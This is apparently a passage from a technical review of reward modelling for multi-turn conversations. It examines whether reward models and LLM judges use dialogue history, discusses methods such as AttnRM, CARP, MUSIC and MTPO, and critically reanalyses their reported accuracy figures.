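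The conclusion that a reward predictor needs at least ten sentences of history depends on how the "true" reward was defined. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues calculated it without human ratings. They replaced some of one speaker's replies with random replies from other dialogues, then subtracted the number of random replies from the number of genuine ones. If three of that speaker's eight replies were replaced, the reward was 5 − 3 = 2.

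A network that reads only one of eight turns can't count how many replies were replaced. The last turn is especially uninformative because replacements start from the first turn, so a dialogue with three random replies has them in turns 1, 2 and 3. Each eight-turn dialogue appears in nine versions, with zero to eight replacements, and the last reply is genuine in all but one. Assuming that a short window holds the most recent sentences, a network that reads only the last turn gets the same input for eight versions whose rewards range from 8 to −6.

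The best window length probably reflects the length of the dialogues. They averaged a little over seven turns, or about 15 utterances, so a window of 25 sentences usually contains the entire dialogue and a window of 50 adds very little. If the dialogues had been twice as long, the best window might well have been longer too.

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues built what this report calls a whole-conversation model. Their results show that scoring a whole conversation requires most of it as input. They don't show how much history a model needs to choose between two final replies, and a correlation with a sum of replaced replies can't be converted into pairwise accuracy.

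### Accuracy at later turns

An easier test is to check whether the accuracy of a reward model that reads the full context changes as conversations get longer. Bai and colleagues did this with reward models they trained on their own data. Accuracy was somewhat higher on the first exchange and almost constant after that.

History could be improving accuracy even though the line is flat, because later comparisons may be harder and offset the gain. By turn 5 on the helpfulness task, the worker has already picked the better reply four times, so the conversation tends to improve as it goes on. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy falls when both replies have high scores, presumably because good replies are harder to tell apart.

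More recent results show the same pattern in longer conversations. In *AMULET*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) tested three open reward models and several LLM judges on pairs from HH-RLHF, WildFeedback and Nectar. They kept only conversations with at least four user messages and reported separate results for those with at least seven. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for four or more user messages and the figure after it is for seven or more.

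| | WildFeedback | Nectar | HH-RLHF (training split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 78.7% → 78.8% | 72.1% → 70.7% | 65.8% → 65.7% |
| QRM reward model, 27B | 72.3% → 72.6% | 75.0% → 74.9% | 64.8% → 63.3% |
| INF-ORM reward model, 70B | 84.1% → 84.3% | 77.7% → 77.6% | 67.4% → 66.1% |
| GPT-4o as judge, plain prompt | 75.1% → 75.0% | 75.8% → 79.7% | 57.6% → 53.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge, labelling each turn first | 72.7% → 72.8% | 76.9% → 79.1% | 60.2% → 58.8% |

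For the reward models, the nine changes range from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.3. Ramnath and colleagues counted a few long conversations as errors because they exceeded the available GPU memory, which may account for some of the losses. They also found a notable number of pairs in which the two replies meant the same thing or were equally plausible, and history won't help a model choose between those.

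The reward models and judges in this table all read the whole conversation, so the table has no measurement of accuracy without the history. It does give some evidence that extra turns don't seriously distract reward models, because accuracy mostly doesn't fall noticeably between four messages and seven. However, the conversations with seven or more messages may differ in other ways, and seven messages is still a short history compared with what some users accumulate.

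The LLM judges' accuracy figures need a correction before they can be compared with the reward models' figures. A judge that sees both replies at once may prefer whichever comes first, so Ramnath and colleagues asked each question twice, with the replies in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the judge picked the right reply both times. A judge guessing at random would score 25% under this rule. A reward model scores each reply separately, so it has to be right only once.

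Ramnath and colleagues also report how often the judge that labels each turn gave different answers in the two orders, so its accuracy can be recalculated without requiring it to be right in both. On the HH-RLHF test split, it was right in both orders on 59.8% of pairs and in only one order on 15.9%. Its average accuracy over the two orders is therefore 59.8 + 15.9/2, or about 68%, compared with 68.7% for the best reward model. Most of the judge's apparent weakness on HH-RLHF comes from the stricter rule that it be right in both orders. On Nectar, the same calculation gives the judge about 82%, compared with 77.7% for the best reward model.

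The labels in that prompt are dialogue acts, which describe what a turn does in the conversation, such as asking a question, giving thanks or complaining about the last answer. The judge has to label every turn before choosing a reply, so it has to go through the history. Accuracy was 4.1 points higher than with the plain prompt on the HH-RLHF test split, 2.6 higher on the training split and 1.1 higher on Nectar, but 2.4 lower on WildFeedback. The improvements may not come from the history, because the judge also labels the two candidate replies, and in about 77% of the HH-RLHF pairs these get different labels. If one reply is labelled as an answer and the other as an apology, the judge may be able to choose between them without the earlier turns.

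### How much history LLM judges get

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had to decide how to show a conversation to a judge. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions. Many of the follow-ups make no sense alone, such as "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A."

Zheng and colleagues tried two layouts for comparing two chatbots. One split the turns into two prompts. The other put both complete conversations into a single prompt and asked the judge to focus on the second question. With separate prompts, the judge could have trouble finding a chatbot's previous response, and they show a case in which GPT-4 referred to the wrong text and reached a wrong verdict. They report that the single prompt greatly reduced this problem, and they chose it.

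This comparison establishes little, which matters because many later benchmarks follow MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues support it with an example and give no accuracy for either layout. In the mistake they describe, the judge refers to the wrong response, but it probably had the right one in its prompt and failed to find it. If so, the comparison concerns how to arrange the history in a prompt, since both layouts included it.

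"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports agreement figures for a judge that sees the full conversation. Excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time on both first and second turns, even though second-turn questions depend on earlier text. The experts agreed with each other 81% of the time on first turns and 82% on second turns. The paper doesn't give agreement for a judge without the earlier turn, which would have been a useful comparison.

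MT-Bench pairs also differ from the pairs used to train most reward models because the two conversations have different histories, with each chatbot answering the follow-up after its own first answer. If the follow-up asks for a rewrite of the first answer, a chatbot that answered poorly starts at a disadvantage. A judge that reads both conversations may also penalise the second answer for faults in the first, despite being instructed to focus on the second question.

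How much of the dialogue LLM judges read still varies, sometimes within a single paper. *Raincheck* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for speeding up chatbots that answer questions about images, using two benchmarks with LLM judges. On MultiVerse, the judge read the dialogue history and saw the image. On ConvBench, it read a fixed caption and the current question, and compared the answer with a reference answer. A lighter version of the chatbots' image processing lowered scores on both benchmarks, and the new method recovered 77.7% of the loss on MultiVerse and 60.4% on ConvBench. We can't tell from these figures whether the judge without history missed some of the recovery, because the benchmarks also differ in their questions, judge models and scoring rules.

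*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 209 tasks in Chinese, each with 12 to 76 turns. In one task, the user mentions owning a cat and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. A chatbot fails if it suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats. For most tasks, three LLM judges check each reply against a list of criteria, one at a time. For each criterion, they receive the full dialogue history and the reply, plus a note on how to treat borderline cases.

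The judges agreed with each other in 94.1% of paired decisions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.835 (a measure like Cohen's kappa, for more than two judges). This agreement doesn't show that the judges were right, since three models can make the same mistake, or that they used the history. Ye and colleagues fixed the correct answer and the criteria before they added the distracting turns, so the criteria already contain much of what matters in the conversation. For example, if a criterion names the flowers that are toxic to cats, a judge can apply it without knowing that the user has a cat.

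A reward model could get similar help. Another model would read the conversation, write down the requirements that still apply, and pass that note to the reward model along with the last message and the reply. This looks promising because the off-the-shelf reward model in Pitis and colleagues' results did much better with a stated criterion than with a description of the user's situation. The note would have to be accurate, though. If it left out the cat, the reward model would lack the same information as a final-pair model.

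## Why reward models neglect the history they are given

A reward model can receive the whole conversation and still behave much like a final-pair model. Dou and colleagues trained one on full conversations, and it lost only 3.5 points of accuracy without the first 90% of the context. The most likely cause is that, in most preference pairs in the training data, a model can predict the winner fairly well from the replies alone.

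### The reply-only shortcut

Both replies in a standard preference pair answer the same context, so a reward model can lower its loss only by using differences between them. Some differences, such as whether a snack contains peanuts, matter only in certain contexts. Others, such as length or tone, predict the label in many contexts, so the model can use them without reading the context.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the score into two parts to separate these cases. With x for the context and y for the reply, the split is:

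r(x, y) = g(y) + c(x, y)

The term g(y), which they call the prompt-free reward, depends only on the reply. The term c(x, y), the prompt-related reward, depends on the reply and the context together. If Δg and Δc are the winner's leads over the loser on each term, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes:

loss = −log σ(Δg + Δc)

The loss depends only on the sum, so increasing Δg lowers it just as much as increasing Δc. Suppose the winner's style alone gives it a lead of 4 points. The predicted probability is then 0.98, and the gradient's magnitude is only 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a pair with equal scores. The reward model will therefore learn very little from this pair, even if annotators chose the winner because it respected an allergy mentioned in turn 1.

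A preference label records which reply won but not why, so it can't correct a model that picks the winner for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry models make up for this by relying on patterns across similar examples, so they tend to learn surface features. Thousands of pairs may show that longer replies win, while only a handful show that replies without peanuts win after a user mentions an allergy.

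The way developers collect preference pairs makes the problem worse. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and multi-turn pairs that differ only in the final turn. Single-turn pairs have no history. The multi-turn pairs do, and a reward model could learn from them that the same kind of reply is good after one history and bad after another. But these datasets rarely repeat the same two replies after a different history that reverses the preference, so ignoring the history seldom makes the model's predictions much worse.

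To solve this problem, a history-conditioned model needs examples in which the two final replies stay the same and a change in the history reverses the label. The reversal data from Pitis and colleagues have this structure, but with single prompts. Pairs that also differ in earlier turns wouldn't directly solve the problem, because they teach a reward model to recognise better and worse earlier replies, which is useful for scoring a whole conversation.

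### Changing the context and keeping the replies

Mao and colleagues tested how much QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, relies on the prompt. They took pairs of replies from two of the model's training datasets, replaced each pair's prompt with other prompts from the same dataset, and measured the score gap between the two replies again. The gaps stayed centred near their original values, which suggests that the replies largely determined them.

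This test is suggestive, but a random new prompt usually makes both replies irrelevant. If a user asks about tax law, two pasta recipes are both useless, and it isn't clear how far apart their scores should be. Some gap in scores may also be legitimate, because a rude or garbled reply is worse than a clear one after almost any prompt.

Dou and colleagues made more targeted edits. In one example, a user planning a plant-based diet asked for tips, and a reply about meal preparation scored 3.06. When the researchers changed the conversation so that the user asked how to reduce their environmental impact, the same reply still scored 2.91. The edit changed the last user message as well as the history, so even a final-pair model could have penalized the reply for no longer fitting.

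Their second example better tests whether a reward model uses the history. A user says early on that they need a laptop for work and browsing, and later asks for laptops "suitable for everyday office work". A reply listing three gaming laptops scored 1.52. The researchers then changed the last message to a request for "a few more laptops", so the user's needs appeared only in the earlier turns. The score rose to 2.36, although gaming laptops were still a poor recommendation.

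Neither example is conclusive, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable across contexts. A better test would measure the gap between the reply's score and that of a second reply, such as one that recommends office laptops.

Dou and colleagues had their reward model compare two replies on the reversal data. When the scenario changed, the model correctly switched its choice in 19% of cases and kept the same favourite in the other 81%. Keeping the same favourite makes it right in one scenario and wrong in the other, so its accuracy would be 19 + 81/2 = 59.5%. The off-the-shelf model that Pitis and colleagues tested reached 74.9% on scenarios, so the degree of neglect varies between reward models.

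### What attention weights can show

Dou and colleagues also measured the model's attention at the last token, where the model computes the score. In each layer, attention gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Averaged over the layers in their heat map, the marker at the start of the input received about 41% of the attention, the marker between the context and the reply 34%, the context itself 15%, and the reply 10%.

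They conclude that the reward model gives too little attention to the context. But the context received more total attention than the reply, even though the deletion test shows that the model depends heavily on the reply. If the context is much longer, each of its tokens may still get less attention than a reply token, but the totals alone aren't evidence of neglect.

The vector of the marker after the context can summarise everything before it, so a reward model that attends to this marker may be using the context indirectly. The marker at the start of the input has no text before it to summarise.

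An attention weight shows which position a layer takes information from, but not what the information is or how much it affects the score. A small weight on a vector with large values can matter more than a large weight on a vector with small ones, and later layers can amplify or discard the result.

The position of useful information may explain part of the pattern. Dou and colleagues divided contexts of more than 300 tokens into ten equal segments and asked GPT-4o whether each segment was relevant to judging the replies. Relevant segments occurred throughout the context but were more common near the end, where the last user message is. A reward model trained on such data can usually do well by using mainly the end of the context, but it will then fail in the less common conversations where an early remark decides which reply is better.

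The researchers also report that their model attends more to the context when it judges a pair correctly, based on tests on RMB, a benchmark outside the model's training data. However, the published heat maps are scaled so that the ten context segments add up to 1, so they show only how attention is spread within the context. For correct judgments, about 26% of this attention went to the first fifth of the context and 16% to the last tenth, compared with 17% and 20% for incorrect judgments. This fits the idea that neglecting early context causes errors, but the two groups contain different conversations, and those differences may explain both the attention pattern and the errors.

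Zang (2025) found a similar pattern on HH-RLHF in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*. Attention accumulated steadily along the input for correctly judged sequences and jumped near the end for misjudged ones. When the input was cut from the front, accuracy stayed stable until about 80% was gone, then fell sharply. But the input includes the reply, so the later cuts may have removed parts of the reply as well as the context.

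Zang attributes this neglect to causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, arguing that it keeps the reward model from interacting with preceding text. That can't be right as stated, because the last token can attend to everything before it. Causal attention does prevent the context tokens from using information in the reply, which may be a real limitation.

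Zang's remedy is to train the reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller model that reads both candidate responses together and in both directions. On HH-RLHF prompts, excluding ties, a chatbot trained with the new reward model beat one trained with a standard reward model in 60.7% of comparisons on helpfulness and 65.6% on harmlessness. HH-RLHF contains multi-turn conversations, but the results combine prompts with and without a history.

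### AttnRM

AttnRM, the method Dou and colleagues propose, changes attention directly during training. First, a language model receives the full context, both replies and one of the ten segments, and labels that segment relevant or irrelevant.

Training then adds two terms to the loss. Let Z be the average attention score of the tokens in the relevant segments, measured from the last token, and let J be a measure of how unevenly those scores are distributed. With subscripts w and l for the winning and losing replies, the new loss is:

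loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l) − (β/2)(Z_w + Z_l) + (γ/2)(J_w + J_l)

The Z term lowers the loss when attention to the relevant segments rises. By itself, it could lead the model to put very high attention on a few tokens, so the J term raises the loss when attention is uneven. The researchers set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.2.

In a sample from RMB, the extra terms raised the share of attention that went to the context, as intended, from about 14% with the standard reward model to 33% with AttnRM. Accuracy improved much less. The table shows results on four tests outside the training data, including those for WARM, an existing method that averages the weights of several reward models.

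| | Standard reward model | WARM | AttnRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 60.21% | 62.55% | 62.59% |
| SHP | 52.05% | 53.19% | 53.97% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 56.24% | 57.03% | 58.08% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 66.68% | 67.41% | 68.31% |
| Average | 58.80% | 60.05% | 60.74% |

AttnRM gains 1.94 points on average, and WARM gains 1.25 without any term that targets the context. Combining the two gives 60.90%, barely more than AttnRM alone. Part of AttnRM's gain may therefore come from a general improvement in robustness.

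These tests also provide little evidence about dialogue history. WebGPT consists of single questions and SHP of single Reddit posts, each with competing answers, and Dou and colleagues don't split the RMB results by number of turns. They also compared chatbots trained with each reward model, using GPT-4o as the judge. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, some of which include earlier turns, the AttnRM chatbot won 38% of comparisons with the standard one and lost 22%. Its advantage was larger on summaries of Reddit posts, where the context is a single prompt, winning 62% and losing 29%.

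In the ablations, the researchers removed parts of AttnRM and again compared the resulting chatbots with the standard one. The figures exclude ties.

| Version of AttnRM | Prompts from HH-RLHF | Prompts from other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Without the term that raises attention | 54.7% | 54.1% |
| Without the term that evens it out | 56.1% | 62.0% |
| Without marked segments | 57.5% | 62.8% |
| Segments marked by Llama 3 | 62.6% | 62.8% |
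| Segments marked by GPT-4o | 63.8% | 65.1% |

The complete version with GPT-4o does best, but each figure seems to rest on about 200 prompts, many of which ended in ties, so the standard error is roughly 5 points. Most differences between neighbouring rows are too small to be meaningful. More attention isn't always better. When the researchers varied β from 0.01 to 2, win rates at both ends were between 55% and 59%. They attribute the decline at high values to too little attention to the reply's quality.

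All these experiments started from Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't known whether larger models or other model families need the same correction. The gaming laptop example is the clearest published case of AttnRM using earlier turns. After the edit, its score for that reply rose only from 1.37 to 1.41, while the standard model's score rose by 0.84. This is a single example, and the problem with comparing scores across contexts applies here too.

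### Training less on reply-only preferences

Mao and colleagues change which pairs the reward model trains on, without modifying its attention. They first estimate Δg, the part of the score gap between two replies that comes from the replies alone. Suppose a reward model scores reply A 3 points above reply B after one context and 1 point below it after another, and both contexts are equally likely. Δg is the number that, when subtracted from both gaps, makes the predicted probability that A wins average one half. Here it is 1, which leaves gaps of +2 and −2. The replies alone therefore give A a 1-point advantage, while the context has a larger effect, shifting the gap by 2 points in either direction.

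If the original gaps were 3.2 and 2.8, the reply-only part would be 3 and the context would add or subtract only 0.2 points. That reward model would score A higher every time. In practice, the method uses many prompts from the dataset and gives more weight to those likely to have produced the two replies. It doesn't require a second reward model.

During training, the method splits each batch into pairs with small reply-only gaps and pairs with large ones. It updates the reward model on the small-gap pairs, including those where the reply-only part favours the loser, and puts the rest back for possible later use. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly because of the replies' style then have less influence.

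The researchers tested this on a version of SHP in which the longer reply won 80% of the time. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, rose from 50.6% with ordinary training to 55.8%. With ordinary preference data and an 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 72% to 82%.

Another experiment came closer to testing the use of context. Mao and colleagues copied each pair in half of the SHP data, added an instruction to the copy asking for either the shortest or the longest possible response, and reversed the copy's label to match the instruction. Ordinary training on the mixture gave 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone. The new method raised the score to 51.6%.

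The reward model could have recovered because it learned to use the added instruction or because it mostly avoided the added pairs. The second explanation is plausible because, as the researchers note, their method gives priority to the original pairs. A direct test would have measured whether the reward model switched its choice when the instruction appeared.

The only multi-turn result is for a chatbot that the researchers trained with DPO on pairs chosen by their reward model. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, it scored 8.44 on the first turn and 8.03 on the second, compared with 7.83 and 6.51 for a chatbot trained using a standard reward model. The larger improvement on follow-up questions is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the reward model uses an earlier exchange, because MT-Bench scores the chatbot's answers.

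Other methods target specific cues in the reply alone. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the information about length, flattery or formatting in the vectors from which the reward model computes its score. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites winning replies without changing their meaning and gives less weight to pairs whose score gap is sensitive to the rewrite. Both can make a shortcut less useful, but neither directly trains the reward model to use context, so a model that can no longer rely on length might rely on another property of the reply instead.

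### Recovering the prompt from the reply

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a good reply should reveal what the user asked. Its method, CARP, trains a decoder to recover the prompt from the reply. The researchers collected 20,000 prompts with four replies each, three of them written by different language models. The replies to each prompt differ in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on what they have in common.

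The decoder works with vectors instead of words. A separate network first turns the reply into a sparse vector, in which only 192 entries are active. The decoder then predicts the vector that Llama 3 8B produces for the prompt. The prediction error, called the Semantic Alignment Score, is low when the reply contains enough information to recover the prompt. With s_w and s_l for the errors of the winner and loser, the training loss becomes:

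loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l + k(s_w − s_l))

Suppose the winner leads by 1 point and also has the lower error, so the added term is −0.5. The loss is then computed from a lead of 0.5 instead of 1, which raises the gradient's magnitude from 0.27 to 0.38. Training on this pair therefore increases the winner's lead more than it would under the ordinary loss. After training, developers use the reward model without the decoder.

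To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues rewrote winning replies to make them longer or more flattering. The original had the lower decoder error in 87.7% of cases. But when winning replies were compared with the losing replies from the same pairs, the winner had the lower error only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the error adds information missing from the preference labels. It may also mean that both replies in a typical pair answer the prompt clearly enough for the decoder to recover it, in which case the error won't help much in choosing between them.

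CARP raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 82.88% to 89.87%, and from difficult chat examples, where it rose from 63.37% to 68.86%. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on ordinary chat and 1.5 on safety. A good answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, which may reveal less about the request than a harmful answer would. CARP switches off the added term in extreme cases of this kind, but accuracy still fell.

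A smaller test measured sensitivity to the prompt more directly. The researchers wrote two long versions of each helpful reply, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly off it. The standard reward model preferred the on-topic version 50% of the time, and the CARP model preferred it 64.2% of the time.

Lu and colleagues trained and tested CARP mainly on single-turn data and left conversations for future work. Extending it may be difficult, because a reply can respect the history without revealing it. In the peanut example, the plain suggestion of yoghurt and fruit is safe, but no decoder could infer the user's allergy from it. A reply that opened with "Since you can't eat peanuts" would be easier to decode but no safer. Applied to whole conversations, the method could favour replies that repeat the user's earlier remarks over replies that only act on them.

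## Scoring whole conversations instead of the final reply

Methods such as AttnRM try to make a reward model use its context, but the model still scores the final reply. A developer may care more about how the whole conversation went, and a score for the whole conversation can disagree with a score for the final reply.

Suppose two users have the same Wi-Fi problem. In conversation A, the assistant asks for the error message and then suggests a fix that works. In conversation B, it first tells the user to reset the laptop to factory settings, which deletes their photos and doesn't fix the Wi-Fi, and then suggests the same fix as in A. Both users end by asking for a written list of the steps. Both lists are correct, but the one in B is easier to follow. B therefore has the better final reply, but most people would probably prefer conversation A.

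An annotator who reads both conversations in full would therefore choose B if asked which final reply is better and A if asked which conversation is better. A whole-conversation reward model is trained on answers to the second question, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The two conversations in a pair may share only their opening message, so anything after it can affect the difference in scores, including the user's later messages. A reward model can't learn how much the deleted photos should count from pairs that differ only in the last reply, because any penalty for the shared turns cancels in the difference in scores.

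### Which turn earned the score

A whole-conversation score complicates reinforcement learning because the policy, the chatbot in training, gets one number for several replies. Working out how much each reply contributed to that number is called credit assignment. If conversation B gets a low score and training applies it to every reply, both the factory reset and the clear list at the end become less likely.

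Such errors average out over many conversations, because clear lists also appear at the end of good ones. But longer conversations require more data for this averaging. Suppose that changing one reply shifts the expected score by δ, and that each of H turns adds independent random variation with variance v. The score then has variance Hv, and the number of conversations needed to detect the shift is proportional to Hv/δ². A ten-turn conversation would need ten times as much data as a single turn with the same δ.

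Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, reduce this problem by holding the history fixed. They stop a conversation at some turn, let the policy write two different replies, continue from each one to the end, and score both finished conversations. Let s be the context at that turn, y and y′ the two replies, and C and C′ the finished conversations, with scores R(C) and R(C′). Let Q(s, y) be the average final score when the policy gives reply y and then carries on as usual. Then:

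E[R(C) − R(C′)] = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)

The shared history can't cause the difference in scores, and luck in the later turns averages out. If conversations that continue with a question about the error message average 0.8, and those that continue with a factory reset average 0.1, asking the question is worth 0.7 more than suggesting the reset at that point.

Doing this at every turn quickly becomes impractical, because four alternative replies at each of five turns produce 4⁵ = 1,024 conversations. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional support dialogues, avoids this exponential growth by combining an immediate reward for each reply with the total reward from the rest of the dialogue. *EIBench* (2026) also rewards individual turns, using changes in a simulated user's emotions and relationship with the chatbot after each reply. *VETTA* (2026) trains a critic, a network that predicts future reward,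 to estimate the value of whole replies and of the tokens within them. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes ITPO, which derives turn-level rewards from the final outcome without training a separate reward model.

### MUSIC

Before anyone can divide up a whole-conversation score, they need a reward model that gives good ones. MUSIC, the method that Li and colleagues proposed in December 2025, generates training pairs in which one conversation is worse at several turns. It works as follows:

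1. Take a conversation from an existing preference dataset, choose one of its turns at random and delete everything after it. Make two copies of what remains.
2. In each copy, have Gemini 1.5 Pro play the user and write the next message.
3. In the better copy, have Gemini play the assistant and answer that message normally. In the worse copy, have it invent a related but different request and write a good answer to that instead.
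4. Add the user message and the answer to each copy, leave out the invented request, and repeat for up to five turns.

For example, a user in the worse copy might ask how to prune a lemon tree and get sound advice on watering one. The bad answer is well written, so a reward model has to compare it with the user's message to notice the problem, which should weaken the reply-only shortcut. But it needs only the message immediately before the answer, so it can learn to spot the mismatch without using earlier turns. The simulated user also reads each copy as it develops, and may repeat a question or complain after an irrelevant answer. A reward model could learn to rely on those reactions.

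Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 from the Skywork preference data, after removing conversations longer than 2,048 tokens. They trained one reward model on the combined data and a baseline on the Skywork pairs alone, both starting from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

The comparison of the two reward models used best-of-N selection in simulated three-turn conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each turn. The reward model being tested picked one, and the conversation continued with that reply. The starting prompts came from Anthropic's HH data and from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the finished conversations in pairs, reading each pair in both orders. It preferred the conversations guided by the MUSIC model on both sets of prompts, and the advantage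 generally grew with the number of candidates.

This is evidence that the MUSIC model picks better replies, but it doesn't show that the model is better at judging earlier turns. The candidates at each turn shared the same history, so the test used both reward models as history-conditioned models. Gemini also wrote the added training data, simulated the user and chose the winners, so the MUSIC model may have learned Gemini's preferences. Li and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the language models they used could affect both the training data and the evaluation.

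Accuracy on RewardBench, which consists mainly of single-turn pairs, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the improvement came from reasoning, which rose from 78.6% to 82.5%. Difficult chat and safety each gained 1.3 points, and ordinary chat lost 0.3. Li and colleagues suggest that coherent multi-turn dialogues may have helped the model assess reasoning. The model could also have learned from the well-written but irrelevant answers to check whether a reply addresses the question, which would help with single-turn pairs too. Since those pairs have no history, the added data must have improved the model in some way other than teaching it to use earlier turns. The same improvement could explain the best-of-N result.

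Both reward models read whole conversations, so the experiment tests the pairs used in training, not the value of history as input. The number of passes through the data also differed between the models. Each model trained for 2,500 steps on 64 pairs at a time, or 160,000 pairs in total, so the baseline went through its data about 2.2 times and the MUSIC model only about 1.5 times. Li and colleagues recommend few passes, such as fewer than two, to limit overfitting, and by that standard the baseline trained for too long. A useful control would add 31,000 pairs made in the same way but with only the final answer degraded. If that model did just as well, differences spread over several turns would not be the reason for the gain.

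### InterMT

Human labels for both single turns and whole conversations allow a more direct comparison. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) contains 32,459 human preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images. Annotators scored and compared individual turns first, then entire conversations. The nine criteria include consistency with earlier dialogue for single turns, and context awareness and task completion for whole conversations.

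The researchers trained judge models on two kinds of pair. In a prefix preference, two candidate replies follow the same history. With z for everything up to and including the current user message, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(z, y_w) − r(z, y_l))

In a chain preference, two conversations share only their opening question x₁. With c_w and c_l for everything that follows in the better and worse conversation, the loss is:

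loss = −log σ(r(x₁, c_w) − r(x₁, c_l))

Training on prefix preferences produces a history-conditioned model, while training on chain preferences produces a whole-conversation model. Chen and colleagues started from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL and did not split conversations with the same opening question between the training and test sets. They report that modelling turn-level preferences captured human judgments better than modelling conversation-level preferences directly. Models trained on one kind of label could also predict the other. Going from conversation labels to turn labels was easier than the reverse, which they attribute to conversation-level preferences being more stable.

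The result favours turn-level labels in practice, but it doesn't show that a good conversation is just a series of good replies. People may find two replies easier to compare than two long conversations, which would make turn-level labels more consistent and easier for any model to predict. A five-turn conversation can also provide five turn-level comparisons but only one comparison of the whole.

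Chen and colleagues also trained judges on the first k turns and tested them on later ones. Accuracy improved as k increased, but less for turns further away. They used the same amount of data and computation for each group, so more data alone can't explain the improvement. The comparison varies which turns provide labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of including more history in the input.

Off-the-shelf LLM judges did poorly on the same kinds of comparison. Chen and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with and without asking them to explain their choices. Accuracy averaged 52.7% on single turns and 52.5% on whole conversations, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the judges are better at evaluating single turns, which is based on a separate task where the judges gave scores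 from 0 to 3. In that task, the correlation with human scores was weak for both, averaging 0.21 for turns and 0.15 for conversations.

### Turn-level and conversation-level feedback in training

The case for conversation-level labels is stronger in reinforcement learning, where a reply also affects what happens next. A clarifying question delays the answer, so it may look worse than an immediate answer when someone compares only those two replies. Whether it was the better choice depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg et al., 2024) gives another example of a seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake but is part of a strategy that raises the final price.

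One test of whole-conversation scoring used simulated lessons in which a teacher chatbot explains a topic to a student. The student may prefer discussion, lectures or hands-on work, and the teacher has to discover which during the lesson. Google's Gemini wrote the original dialogues and judged which dialogues were better, based on a description of good teaching. The teacher and student were much smaller T5 language models.

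Shani and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback for training the teacher:

- For immediate turn-level feedback, a language model saw two possible replies and judged which would have the better effect on the overall conversation.
- For delayed turn-level feedback, the researchers continued the lesson from both replies and used a comparison of the finished lessons to label the two replies.
- For conversation-level feedback, they compared complete lessons and trained the teacher on the result for the lesson as a whole.

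With a standard reward model and Flan-T5 XL as the judge, the teacher trained on conversation-level feedback won an average of 60.1% of comparisons against immediate turn-level feedback and 59.2% against delayed turn-level feedback over several training runs. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, a conversation-level teacher with 770 million parameters won 54.8% of comparisons against immediate feedback, and one with 3 billion won 82%.

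Delayed feedback was no better than immediate feedback, winning only 48.5% of comparisons between the two. This is surprising, because delayed feedback uses the outcome of the lesson to assign credit to a particular reply. Shani and colleagues point out that the labels depend on how the policy at the time of labeling would have continued the lesson, so they become out of date as training changes the policy. They also suggest that turn-level pairs compare only replies that share a history, so the pairs provide no information about whether the conversation should have gone differently from the start.

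The paper's method, MTPO, uses conversation-level feedback without first turning it into a score. A preference model reads two complete conversations and predicts which is better, and the policy learns by competing against itself. For the smaller teacher, a variant of MTPO beat immediate turn-level feedback in 72.3% of comparisons judged by Gemini Ultra. For the larger teacher, the two entries for this comparison conflict, implying 93.1% and 95.1%. These margins reflect both the feedback and the training algorithm, so the comparisons that use a standard reward model throughout are more informative about feedback alone.

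The teachers read the earlier dialogue under all three kinds of feedback, so the gains again come from what the labels measure. The experiments show that turn-level feedback can train a worse chatbot, but they used simulated students and a language model's judgment of good teaching, so the difference might be smaller or larger with real users.

### Training on conversations the policy no longer has

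A common shortcut is to train the policy only on the last reply in each stored conversation, treating everything before it as fixed context. An older policy usually wrote the earlier replies. If that policy never asked clarifying questions but the new one often does, the new policy will have to continue conversations in which the user has just answered such a question, even though it saw no such conversations in training. Gao and colleagues call this difference between the inputs in training and those in use covariate shift.

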